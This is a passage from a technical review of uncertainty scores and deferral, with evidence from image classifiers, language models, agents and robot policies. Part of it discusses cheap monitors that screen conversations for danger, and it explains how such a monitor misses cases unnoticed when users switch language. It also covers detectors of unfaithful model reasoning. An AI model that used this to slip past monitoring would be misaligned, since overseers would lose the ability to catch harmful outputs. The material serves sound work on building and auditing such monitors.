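Ovadia and colleagues tested two last-layer methods, a variational distribution over the last layer's weights and dropout applied only before the last layer. Both did worse than the ordinary network on distorted photographs and on house numbers. A Gaussian process used as the last layer was no better than either. On the newsgroup messages, the variational and dropout methods gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network, especially when the test included text from an unrelated source. All these comparisons used the predicted class probabilities, so they did not test how well the last layer's variance would have ranked the same cases.

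In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) later tested the epinet, a small network attached to a frozen image classifier. The epinet receives the image itself as well as the last-layer features. It also receives a random input that makes its predictions vary, and their spread can represent epistemic uncertainty. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the classifier with the epinet made about as many errors as the frozen classifier alone and was slightly better calibrated. Its confidence was also better than the frozen classifier's at identifying photographs of unfamiliar objects, but little better than guessing.

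The epinet was far better at joint predictions, which give probabilities for the labels of several images at once. Joint predictions matter for epistemic uncertainty because they show whether learning one label would change the prediction for another. So the epinet had apparently learned something about which uncertainty more data would resolve, but its average confidence on a single image did not reflect this. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the spread of its predictions would be a better trigger for deferral.

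### Corrupted photographs and another hospital's slides

More recent work by Rabanser and Papernot measured abstention directly. They pooled 15 kinds of corruption at each severity and found that the gap to a perfect ranking widened on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The gap also widened when they tested a classifier that detects cancer in tissue images on slides from a hospital that was not in its training data.

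The slide result is more relevant to a hospital because the shift arose naturally. Differences in equipment or sample preparation can change how an image looks even when a pathologist can still recognize the tumour. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that under such shifts abstention stops isolating the easy cases and the classifier becomes overconfident in its mistakes. They recommend combining abstention with a more robust ranking or a way of detecting the shift.

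These experiments used the highest softmax probability as the score. Rabanser's thesis, which reports the same tests, gives this as the default score and a ResNet-18 as the usual network. The results are therefore evidence that softmax confidence fails under distribution shift. An epistemic variance computed from frozen features might do better or worse.

### Sixteen frozen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

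In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) kept 16 image encoders frozen and trained only a linear output layer on each, using four datasets of satellite and aerial images. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. On clean images, the satellite encoders had an average accuracy of 0.847 and a calibration error of 0.034, compared with 0.839 and 0.038 for the encoders trained on photographs.

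They then corrupted the test images in three ways, at five levels of severity. Artificial cloud and shadow covered from a fifth to all of the pixels. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector, and motion blur smeared the image along the direction of flight. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all 16 encoders.

| Corruption | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
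| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Confidence fell far less than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the calibration error averaged about 0.50, almost always because the models were overconfident. Their confidence therefore averaged roughly 65%, while only 15% of their answers were right. Cloud covered every pixel, so some of these images may have been impossible to classify, but a system should defer on such images.

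Testing on clean images did not show which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clean images and again at cloud severity 3. Kendall's rank correlation between the two orders was 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. This figure is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the agreement declined in the same way for noise and blur.

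### Whether abstaining still helped

For the abstention test, Lehmann and colleagues deferred the 10% of images with the lowest maximum softmax probability. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the remaining images. As the corruption grew more severe, the gain shrank to nothing, and for a few encoders deferral slightly lowered accuracy, which is worse than deferring images at random.

The vanishing gain is weaker evidence against softmax confidence than it looks, because even a perfect ranking gains little when accuracy is low. If a model is right about only 15% of images, deferring a tenth of them using a perfect ranking raises its accuracy on the rest only to 16.7%. Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which covers all thresholds. It is zero for a perfect ranking and −a × ln(a) for a random one, where *a* is the model's accuracy. The next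 table compares their figures with what this formula gives for the average accuracies.

| | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Most that deferring 10% could add | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Excess area, softmax confidence | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess area, random ranking | about 0.15 | about 0.37 | about 0.28 |

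The excess area was about a quarter of that for a random ranking on clean images, about half at severity 3 and about 70% at severity 5, so softmax confidence lost much of its ability to rank errors as severity increased. The comparison is rough because it applies the formula to averages over encoders and datasets.

The larger problem for an operator is that no fixed deferral rate would have been appropriate. With clouds this heavy, the system should have deferred nearly everything, but many scores did not cross a threshold chosen on clean images. Averaged over all the corruptions and the 15 trained encoders, 9.9% of test images had features far from those of their clean versions and received a wrong answer with confidence above 90%. Even a 90% confidence threshold would not have deferred any of them.

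Lehmann and colleagues did not repeat the abstention test with an epistemic variance or a distance in feature space, though they suggest such distances as a promising alternative for future work. The closest evidence comes from the driving simulator of Postels and colleagues, where DDU, which uses a feature density, did worse than chance. DDU does not use an ordinary frozen encoder, but its result is a reason not to assume that replacing softmax solves the problem.

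### Replacing the output layer

Lehmann and colleagues tested three ways of improving the probabilities themselves. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which they chose using 400 clean images. At cloud severity 3, the satellite encoders' average calibration error was 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it. This is unsurprising, since the clean images carry no information about how overconfident the model will be under cloud. Ovadia and colleagues had seen the same failure.

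The second attempt was an ensemble of five linear output layers on the same frozen features. Lehmann and colleagues call it a deep ensemble, but only the output layers differ. The ensemble reduced the calibration error somewhat for many encoders, but the remaining error was large. For one satellite encoder, it reduced the error by 0.026 at cloud severity 3 and increased it by 0.027 at severity 5.

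A Gaussian-process output layer had the largest effect. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lower confidence on every image could produce this pattern, because it would be appropriate under heavy cloud but not on clean images. It would not change how the cases rank by confidence, so it would not help an operator who defers a fixed share of them. There is no abstention test for this output layer, so whether its ranking improved is unknown.

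The choice of kernel may also have limited the Gaussian process. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a kernel based on the distance between feature vectors, but training was unstable for several encoders, so they switched to a linear kernel. As the earlier comparison of kernels showed, a linear kernel can assign little variance to an input far from all the training data.

### Features that barely move

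Lehmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how a set of images is arranged in feature space before and after corruption. A value of 1 means the relative arrangement is unchanged. In the layer that feeds the output, CKA averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those trained on everyday photographs. Corruption thus changed the arrangement less in the satellite encoders, although their accuracy under corruption was no better.

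Rigid features were associated with overconfidence. As an image's features moved further from those of its clean version, confidence fell slightly for the photograph encoders (a rank correlation of about −0.17) and hardly at all for the satellite encoders (−0.07). For the satellite encoders, 14% of test images had both a large shift in features and a confident mistake, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. In all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, encoders with more rigid features tended to have a larger increase in calibration error, although the correlation was statistically significant in only six.

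A plausible explanation is that the satellite encoders had learned to ignore disturbances, so the output layer received nothing that would lower its confidence. This would be similar to feature collapse but milder, because the corrupted image loses the details needed to classify it while its features stay close to those of a clean image. If so, a last-layer score would also be less reliable on these images.

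The evidence linking rigid features to confident mistakes is correlational, as Lehmann and colleagues stress. The two groups of encoders also differed in size, architecture and training method. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, had rigid features but the lowest share of confident mistakes of any encoder, so rigidity alone does not cause them.

A distance-based score may also still work when CKA is high. CKA subtracts each image set's average feature vector before comparing the sets. If cloud shifted the features of every image by the same large amount, CKA would still be 1, but the Mahalanobis distance from the training classes could rise sharply. One could settle this by computing last-layer distances or variances for the same corrupted images and checking how many of the confident mistakes they flag.

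### Watching a threshold in use

Since a threshold can fail without warning, the operator needs to check it after deployment. The easiest way is to count deferrals. If the hospital expects to defer 10% of its scans, a batch of 500 should produce about 50 deferrals, with a standard deviation of about 7. Fewer than 30 or more than 70 would be a strong sign that the scores have shifted. A sudden drop matters as much as a rise, because degraded scans may be passing without review.

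A more sensitive check compares the features of recent cases with those of the held-out ones. Rabanser and Papernot recommend two-sample tests such as maximum mean discrepancy, which check whether two sets of feature vectors have the same distribution. These tests can detect changes across a batch that are too small to notice in a single case. Suppose a new scanner raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations. That is within normal variation for one scan, but the average of 400 scans has a standard error of only 0.05 standard deviations, so the rise is easy to detect.

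Batch tests are much weaker against rare cases. If 1% of scans start to show abscesses, and those scans score three standard deviations higher than usual, the average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations. A batch would need about 10,000 scans for that rise to reach three standard errors. If the scans with abscesses have the same features as benign scans, no test on those features will detect them, however large the batch. Tests also react to harmless changes, and a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise one about every three weeks.

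The hospital needs correct labels for answered cases to tell whether the risk itself has changed. It can get them by sending a random sample of answered scans to a radiologist who does not know the model's answer. Suppose it audits 1% of answered scans, or 90 for every 10,000 scans it receives. If the selective risk has jumped from 0.1% to 2%, there is an 84% chance that those 90 include at least one error. Confirming that the risk is still below 0.1% would take much longer, because it requires 3,000 audits without an error, or about 330,000 scans received at this rate.

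Such an audit also needs labels with an error rate below the target risk. If the radiologist mislabels one scan in 200, auditing 3,000 scans will produce about 15 false disagreements, compared with three real errors at a risk of 0.1%. A second reader would have to resolve each disagreement, and errors that the model and the first reader share would still go unnoticed. Reviewers already label the deferred cases, but those labels can't replace an audit, because the system selected those cases for being unusual.

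The hospital can use its audits more efficiently by checking a larger share of the answered scans where errors are most likely. For example, it might audit every answered scan from a new scanner and 1% of the rest, then count each error in the second group a hundred times when estimating the overall risk. The hospital would then detect problems with the new scanner sooner, without biasing the estimate.

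### A stated operating range

Some conditions can be ruled out before the network processes the input. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) defines a robot's operational design domain as the conditions in which its designers intended it to operate safely. Standards for autonomous vehicles treat it as critical to check that the vehicle is still inside that domain.

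A hospital could likewise list the scanner models, software versions, body parts and patient ages that its tests covered, and send everything else to a radiologist regardless of the score. A satellite system could measure cloud cover separately and reject images with too much of it. These rules work even when the features are rigid, because they don't depend on them. But the operator has to know in advance which conditions matter. Williams and colleagues show a photograph of a horse on a road, and their network had no class for horses. Rules about weather, lighting and road type would not have excluded the photograph.

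Williams and colleagues' remedy trains the network on unlabelled images from the new surroundings. The network labels each pixel by comparing its features with a typical feature vector for each class, and marks the pixel as uncertain if none is similar enough. During training, it processes two altered versions of the same image, and where it assigns a pixel the same class in both, the researchers treat that class as probably right. They report that this improved the AUROC for uncertainty by up to 10.7% over other methods in the hardest of their three driving environments.

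The method avoids labelling by checking consistency instead of correctness, but consistent predictions can still be wrong. If a network calls the horse "vegetation" in both versions, its mistake would count as reliable. The method also retrains the network, so it can't be used when the features must stay frozen.

If a check shows that a threshold has failed, the safest response is to defer every affected case until enough new labelled cases are available. For a target error rate of 0.1%, the operator again needs at least 3,000 answers without an error, all on cases from the new source. Adapting the network to the new data may improve its accuracy, and Rabanser and Papernot list several ways to do so. But any method that changes the earlier layers also changes the features, so the operator has to refit the uncertainty score and choose its threshold again.

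## Whether the evidence carries over to language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the frozen layers turn the preceding text into features, usually called a hidden state, and the output layer turns these into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone with access to the hidden states can therefore compute the usual last-layer scores for each token, but combining them into a score for the whole answer is harder.

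### From tokens to answers

The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a ten-token answer scores 0.82 and a hundred-token answer 0.13. Many studies therefore take the geometric mean over the answer's T tokens:

average confidence = exp((1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens))

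Perplexity ranks answers the same way, since high perplexity means low average confidence. But averaging can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence recommends a drug dose. If the dose token has a probability of 0.5 and the other 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the average confidence is still about 96%.

Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might start its answer with "Paris" half the time and with "The" or "It" otherwise. "Paris" then has a probability of only 0.5 as the first token, although the model's answer never varies. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how spread out the groups are, but this takes much more compute than generating a single answer.

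### Confident errors after post-training

After a language model has learned from raw text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this post-training increases the number of confident mistakes. They put 22,267 factual questions to five models before and after post-training and counted the wrong answers with an average confidence of at least 95%. Each model gave between 38 and 104 such answers before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 after it, 10 to 35 times as many.

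Confident correct answers also became more common after post-training, so selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model answers, is a fairer measure. With a 95% confidence threshold, Mistral-7B would have answered 11% of the questions before post-training and got 3.9% of those wrong. Afterwards it would have answered 25% of the questions and got 25% of those wrong, so an operator who kept the old threshold would have had about six times the error rate.

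Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but for LLaMA-3-8B the chat format accounts for most of it. The count rose from 18 before post-training to 637 after it, but fell to 108 when they gave the post-trained model questions without the chat format.

Asking the same question again seldom exposes these confident errors. When ten more answers were sampled for each question, about 68% of the confident errors recurred with the same false name. Among confident answers, agreement between samples separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, barely better than chance.

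The best score tested on these answers was the entropy of the token probabilities at the final layer, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. To catch 95% of the confident errors, an operator would also have to defer 85% of the confident correct answers from Mistral and 76% of those from Qwen. In a separate test on a LLaMA model, an entropy threshold set to remove at most 3% of the correct answers caught only 4.8% of the confident errors.

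Abstaining on the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. A perfect ranking would have deferred only errors and raised both above 92%. The deferred answers included about 30% of Mistral's confident errors and 37% of Qwen's, while random deferral would catch 20%.

These results make confidence look worse than it is overall, because the tests left out every answer below 95% confidence. About nine in ten of Mistral's wrong answers were below that level, so a 95% threshold would have deferred them, along with 55% of the correct answers. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and many of the questions concerned obscure people and places. The study did not test a Bayesian variance or a density computed from the hidden states, so its evidence against token confidence does not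 apply directly to those scores.

### Probes that learn from past errors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. To build one that predicts mistakes, an operator collects answers, labels them right or wrong, and usually fits a logistic regression to the hidden state h:

predicted chance of error = sigmoid(wᵀh + b)

Running the probe takes little more than one multiplication per feature. Huang and colleagues trained such probes at several depths of three versions of Mistral-7B, on equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. The probes' AUROC was about 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31 of 32. Final-layer entropy reached only 0.686 on a similar task, so the hidden states apparently contain information about errors that the token probabilities lack.

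Part of the probes' advantage may come from detecting the type of question. Huang and colleagues tested them on held-out questions from the same two collections they were trained on, and one of these has far more questions about obscure subjects. By the paper's counts, that collection supplied 72% of the post-trained model's confident errors but only 50% of its confident correct answers. A probe that detected only which collection a question came from would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.61, without distinguishing right from wrong answers within either collection. Its advantage could vanish on a new collection.

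A probe estimates how often the model was wrong in similar labelled cases. A Bayesian variance estimates how poorly the training data cover an input, and it needs no error labels. Suppose hidden states have two features, and the second is zero in all of the probe's training questions. Weight decay then keeps the probe's weight on that feature at zero. If a question from a new subject has the hidden state (0, 5), the probe predicts the error rate implied by its constant term, say 10%. Bayesian regression on the same training data, with a prior strength of 1, gives this input a variance of 25.

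Applying the Laplace approximation to the probe's own weights would combine the two approaches. In this example, it would raise the predicted chance of error from 10% to about 34%, which might be enough to trigger deferral. The combination helps only if the new subject produces unusual hidden states. A probe can also catch errors that the variance misses. If the model has learned a common misconception from plenty of text, the variance is low, but a probe trained on corrected answers may recognize the pattern.

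### Whether probes transfer

The best way to test whether an error probe transfers is to leave one subject at a time out of training, then measure the probe's misses and false alarms on that subject. The closest published evidence concerns a related problem. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer, using 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight model families on four kinds of problems.

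Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when the subject, model or language changed. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, when the language changed. Detectors trained on one model and applied to another in the same family scored 0.58 to 0.66. Training on three or four models raised AUROC on new models to 0.65, but a detector at that level would still be a weak trigger for deferral.

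Mohammad and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs rather than from the change in data, so averaging a detector over four random seeds helped almost as much as their method, a hidden-state detector trained to ignore irrelevant changes. Their detector had to abstain on 51% of cases to meet its error guarantee.

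A probe that detects wrong answers might transfer better than one that detects unfaithful reasoning. But an operator who has tested a probe only on questions like those in its training data has little reason to rely on it for other kinds of questions.

### Distance without the training data

Density and distance scores need a reference set, which for an image classifier is normally the training data. A language model may have been trained on trillions of tokens, and its users usually cannot access them. Even if they could, the linear Bayesian variance would be of limited use after so much data. If the squared feature along a rarely used direction averages 0.0001, a trillion tokens still add 100 million to the data term for that direction. The variance of a typical input would then be tiny, whether or not the model could answer correctly.

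In practice, researchers use a smaller collection of familiar inputs, so the distance measures how much a question differs from that collection rather than from everything the model has learned. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on Qwen3 models that choose from a numbered list of options. It averaged the final-layer hidden states over each question's tokens and measured the distance from that average to the nearest familiar questions.

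Risk scores based only on these distances separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.54 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Scores based on the models' option probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.81. Saeed and colleagues explain that some unfamiliar tasks were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that resembled the familiar ones.

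The same distance reliably detected one kind of change in the data but not another. When a stream of familiar questions switched to a new subject, an alarm based on the distance went off in at least 97% of runs, after about a dozen questions on average. The alarm almost never went off when the frequencies of the correct answers changed. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's predicted answers detected that change in 95% of runs with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one.

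### A learned risk score against plain confidence

Saeed and colleagues left distance out of their main risk score. They trained a logistic regression to predict errors from features of the option probabilities, including the highest probability, the gap to the next option and the number of options. The full SHIFT-JEV system also checked whether the model was likely to write something other than an option and, for the smaller model, whether reordering the options changed its answer. Each method used a threshold with a statistical guarantee for data like the calibration data, with a target error rate of 10%.

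The researchers then tested each model 27 times on shifted data, using three random seeds in each of nine settings. The settings included banking requests with 77 possible labels, exam questions, and familiar questions with reworded options.

| Model and score | Share answered | Average error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, highest probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 |
| 0.6B, learned score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 |
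| 0.6B, full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 |
| 4B, highest probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| 4B, learned score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
| 4B, full SHIFT-JEV | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |

The learned score clearly helped the smaller model, but it hardly changed the ranking of cases. Its area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.228, compared with 0.229 for the highest probability. For the larger model, the learned score did slightly worse, at 0.096 compared with 0.090. The benefit apparently came from a threshold that worked better across tasks. A highest probability of 0.6 is near chance with two options but well above it with 77, so a single threshold may not suit both.

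Plain confidence, the highest-probability score, did better on models without fine-tuning. With the untuned Qwen models, SHIFT-JEV could not certify any threshold at the 10% target, so it answered nothing. Plain confidence answered 24% of shifted inputs with the smaller model, exceeding the target in seven settings, and 53% with the larger model, without exceeding it in any. It also never exceeded the target on Phi-4-mini, a model from another family. Saeed and colleagues therefore consider it a reasonable choice for an unadapted model.

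At a stricter target of 5%, full SHIFT-JEV abstained on nearly every shifted input, even with the fine-tuned models. It also failed a simple test in which the researchers removed the correct option. The system still answered about 60% of these questions, although every remaining option was wrong. Distance could not have helped, because it depended only on the question's text, which had not changed.

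### Bayesian output heads and adapters

The Bayesian output heads described earlier also work on language models, but the tests on OPT-175B and GPT-2 covered only film-review classification. For other tasks, researchers often make a low-rank adapter Bayesian instead. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If the hidden state has 3,584 numbers and the rank is 8, A has only 8 rows of 3,584 entries.

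Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, placed a short vector s between the two matrices:

W = W₀ + B × diag(s) × A

The method learns a Gaussian distribution over the eight numbers in s, which takes 16 parameters per adapted layer and 912 for the whole seven-billion-parameter model. An earlier method with a separate variance for every entry of A needed about 1.6 million. To make a prediction, it draws ten values of s for each layer, runs the model once for each draw and averages the probabilities. This saves memory but takes about ten times as much computation per question as a single run. The method also changes layers throughout the network, so it isn't a last-layer score.

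The study trained adapters on school science questions and tested them on 100 university chemistry questions, where accuracy was around 50%. All the methods were far from calibrated, with calibration errors of 23% for ordinary fine-tuning, 19% for an ensemble of three adapters and 14% to 17% for the Bayesian adapters. The Laplace version had the lowest error on the chemistry questions, but on one set of questions from the same source as its training data, its error was 38%, compared with 10% for ordinary fine-tuning.

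Bayesian adapters had a smaller and less consistent advantage on a 32-billion-parameter model, where ordinary fine-tuning was already better calibrated and an ensemble often did best. Samplawski and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and did not measure how well any method ranked errors, so it is unclear whether the adapters would improve deferral.

Comparisons of these methods also disagree with one another. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did badly on text classification with fine-tuned large language models. A variational distribution over the last layer gave the highest accuracy by a wide margin, but fitting a Gaussian to weights saved during training gave the best calibration.

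### Handing single steps to a larger model

A language model agent takes many actions in a row, and a system can decide at each step whether to defer. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small model with a larger, more expensive one. The small model writes out its reasoning, then names an action. If the perplexity of the action is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

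The choice between scores was based on 2,411 steps by the small model that GPT-5.2 had labeled as helpful or unhelpful. Perplexity identified unhelpful steps with an AUROC of 0.684 when computed on the action and 0.616 when computed on the reasoning. Semantic entropy on the action reached 0.665, lower than perplexity even though it needs several samples.

The main test used 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with at most 50 steps per task. The results below use Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

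| Method | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | about $45 |

Compared with using GPT-5.2 alone, deferral triggered by perplexity made about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2, cost about 64% less and completed at least as many tasks. It gained 12.5 percentage points over the small model, but random deferral gained 8.7. The 3.8-point difference is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, so most of the benefit came from occasionally using a better model rather than from choosing when to use it. In MiniGrid, a navigation game, deferral by perplexity completed 95% of tasks, compared with 93% for random deferral and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

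Deferral also changes the cases the system sees later. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold from runs without the large model, aiming for five calls to it per task, but the system made only about 3.6. When GPT-5.2 corrected a bad step, the small model presumably had fewer uncertain steps afterwards. Many of the calls in ALFWorld came late in a task, after the small model had gone wrong. A late call may be acceptable when the agent can retrace its steps, but it doesn't help after an irreversible action.

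### A cheap monitor before a costly one

The same arrangement can check answers instead of actions, using a score that takes little compute to select which ones a more compute-intensive model reviews. The compute saved depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. If an operator used final-layer entropy to catch 95% of the confident errors in Huang and colleagues' data, the second model would review about 88% of Mistral's confident answers and 81% of Qwen's, which would save little compared with having it check everything.

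Deferral saves more compute when the events to be detected are rare. Suppose a probe screens a million conversations, 100 of which are dangerous, and forwards the ones it flags to a model that takes more compute to run. If the probe flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the rest, it forwards about 10,100 and saves 99% of the second model's work. The other ten dangerous conversations never reach the second model.

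Suppose users switch to a language in which the probe catches only half of the dangerous conversations. The number it forwards falls by 40, which nobody would notice. Checking a random 10,000 of the conversations it did not forward would find an average of 0.5 dangerous ones. To detect the problem, the operator would have to test the probe on known dangerous examples in the new language.

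## Whether deferring improves the result

Selective risk leaves out the deferred cases, so it does not show whether deferring improves the result. Showing that requires counting the answered and deferred cases together.

### The formula for combined success

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting case *i* right, and sᵢ the chance that whoever receives the case after a deferral gets it right. Keller and colleagues, who attached a Gaussian-process variance to a robot-control model, calculate the success rate of the combined system as

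combined success = (1/n) × Σᵢ [pᵢ + dᵢ × (sᵢ − pᵢ)]

where n is the number of cases and dᵢ is 1 if the system defers case *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Each deferral therefore adds the reviewer's advantage on that case, which can be negative.

In the running example, the model would get 70% of the deferred cases right. A reviewer who gets 90% of them right raises the combined success rate from 95% to 97%, while one who gets 60% right lowers it to 94%.

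The formula also changes which cases the system should defer. Suppose the operator can review 1,000 cases and must choose between two groups of that size.

| Group of 1,000 | Model right | Reviewer right | Errors removed by review | Errors removed by a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 50% | 55% | 50 | 500 |
| Rare tumours | 70% | 95% | 250 | 300 |

The reviews should go to the rare tumours, even though the model makes more mistakes on the blurred scans. Chow's rule weighs the chance of an error against the loss from a deferral, so it wrongly prioritises the blurred scans if it assigns the same loss to every deferral. A score that ranks the model's errors perfectly makes the same mistake.

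Epistemic scores would send the rare tumours to review first, while softmax confidence would prioritise the blurred scans. This is an argument for epistemic scores that measuring error detection alone would miss. Keller and colleagues similarly argue that deferring a case brings no expected gain when randomness affects both decision makers alike.

### What a perfect reviewer hides

Some studies assume that the reviewer gets every deferred case right. Then sᵢ is always 1, no deferral can do harm, and even random deferral appears to help. The assumption also gives an uncertainty score credit for deferring cases that nobody can resolve.

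In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect sight-threatening diabetic eye disease using 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States. They then tested the networks on 2,929 photographs from India, taken with different equipment. They measured performance on the images the networks did not refer, at different referral rates, and did not include a human reviewer.

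The next table gives each network's accuracy when it referred the half of the Indian images it was least certain about. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | All images | Kept half | Referred half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Distribution over the last layer's weights | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.5% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 87.5% | 92.4% | 82.6% |
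| Distribution over the weights of all layers | 84.1% | 92.1% | 76.1% |

Referring the most uncertain half of the images to a perfect expert would raise the ordinary network's combined accuracy from 86.2% to 93.8%, a gain of 7.6 points. But referring a random half to the same expert would gain 6.9 points, so the uncertainty score accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement. If the expert got 90% of the referred images right, the total gain would be only 2.6 points. An expert who got less than 84.8% of them right would lower the combined accuracy.

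The second row is this benchmark's closest match to a last-layer score. It is an imperfect test because training presumably also shaped the earlier layers, and the score measured total uncertainty rather than only the epistemic part.

Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, referring the Indian images by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. That is too harsh if judged by accuracy, since every method was more accurate on the half of the images it kept than on all of them. They rely on the AUC, the chance that the network rates a random diseased eye as more likely to be diseased than a random healthy one. For the ordinary network, the AUC fell from 92.2% on all images to 80.1% on the kept half and 55.4% when the network kept only 30%. For the last-layer version, it fell from 94.1% to 90.6% and then 77.2%.

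A falling AUC can be a sign of missed disease even when accuracy is high. Suppose the network keeps 1,000 images and confidently labels them all healthy, but 140 show disease. No doctor sees those 140 patients. The network's accuracy is still 86%, but its AUC may be close to 50%.

### A stronger robot policy as the reviewer

Keller and colleagues tested deferral to a second decision maker that makes mistakes. They used SmolVLA, a trained model, or policy, that controls a robot arm from two camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position. The robot performed ten simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

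For each of three random seeds, the researchers trained a primary policy on 1,437 demonstrations covering only three of the ten tasks. A supervisor policy with the same architecture learned from all 1,693 demonstrations, which covered all ten. Both policies attempted each task three times from each of 50 starting situations. The researchers repeated the test after the primary had gone through ten rounds of training on additional, randomly chosen demonstrations.

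The supervisor succeeded in 78–81% of its attempts. The primary succeeded in 24% at first and in about half after the extra training. Referring every case to the supervisor would therefore have worked well, and the score was meant to reduce the supervisor's work.

The study compared two Gaussian-process scores computed from different frozen features. One used the final states of the part of the model that processes images and text. The other used the last hidden state before the action output, so it is closer to a last-layer score. The main alternative was the disagreement between two separately trained policies.

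Since a better supervisor makes even random referral helpful, Keller and colleagues normalized the gain:

normalized gain = (area between the score's curve and random referral) / (area between the best possible curve and random referral)

Each curve shows combined success as the share of situations referred to the supervisor grows from zero to one. The best possible curve comes from ranking the situations, in hindsight, by the supervisor's actual advantage. Suppose this advantage is 60, 20, 0 and 0 percentage points in four situations. A score that ranks them in this order has a normalized gain of 1. Swapping the first two lowers the gain to 0.6, and random referral has an expected gain of 0.

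| Ranking | All tasks together | Within tasks, standard | Within tasks, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, image and text features | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Variance, features before the action output | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Disagreement of two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 | not reported |

Across all tasks, the single-policy scores matched the ensemble, and the intervals for the differences included zero. Scoring 500 situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the first single-policy score, 8.9 minutes with the second, and 38.8 minutes with the ensemble.

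A plain count of each task's training demonstrations did as well as the uncertainty score. Before the extra training, the primary almost always failed at the seven tasks it had never seen and usually succeeded at the other three. Any score that could tell the two groups apart would have done well, and an operator with a list of the training tasks could have told them apart without a score. A score could still be useful for a new task missing from the list or an altered scene within a familiar task, which a count cannot assess.

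Even so, the savings were modest. Keller and colleagues calculated the largest share of situations the primary could handle without deferring while combined success stayed within two points of the supervisor's. That share was 26% and 30% for the two variance scores, 21% for the ensemble and 32% for the count.

### Ranking situations within a task

Keller and colleagues also deferred the same share of situations within each task, so that a score could not gain an advantage by recognizing the task. Under standard conditions, the best score had a normalized gain of 0.11 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20), and it was the only score whose interval was entirely above zero.

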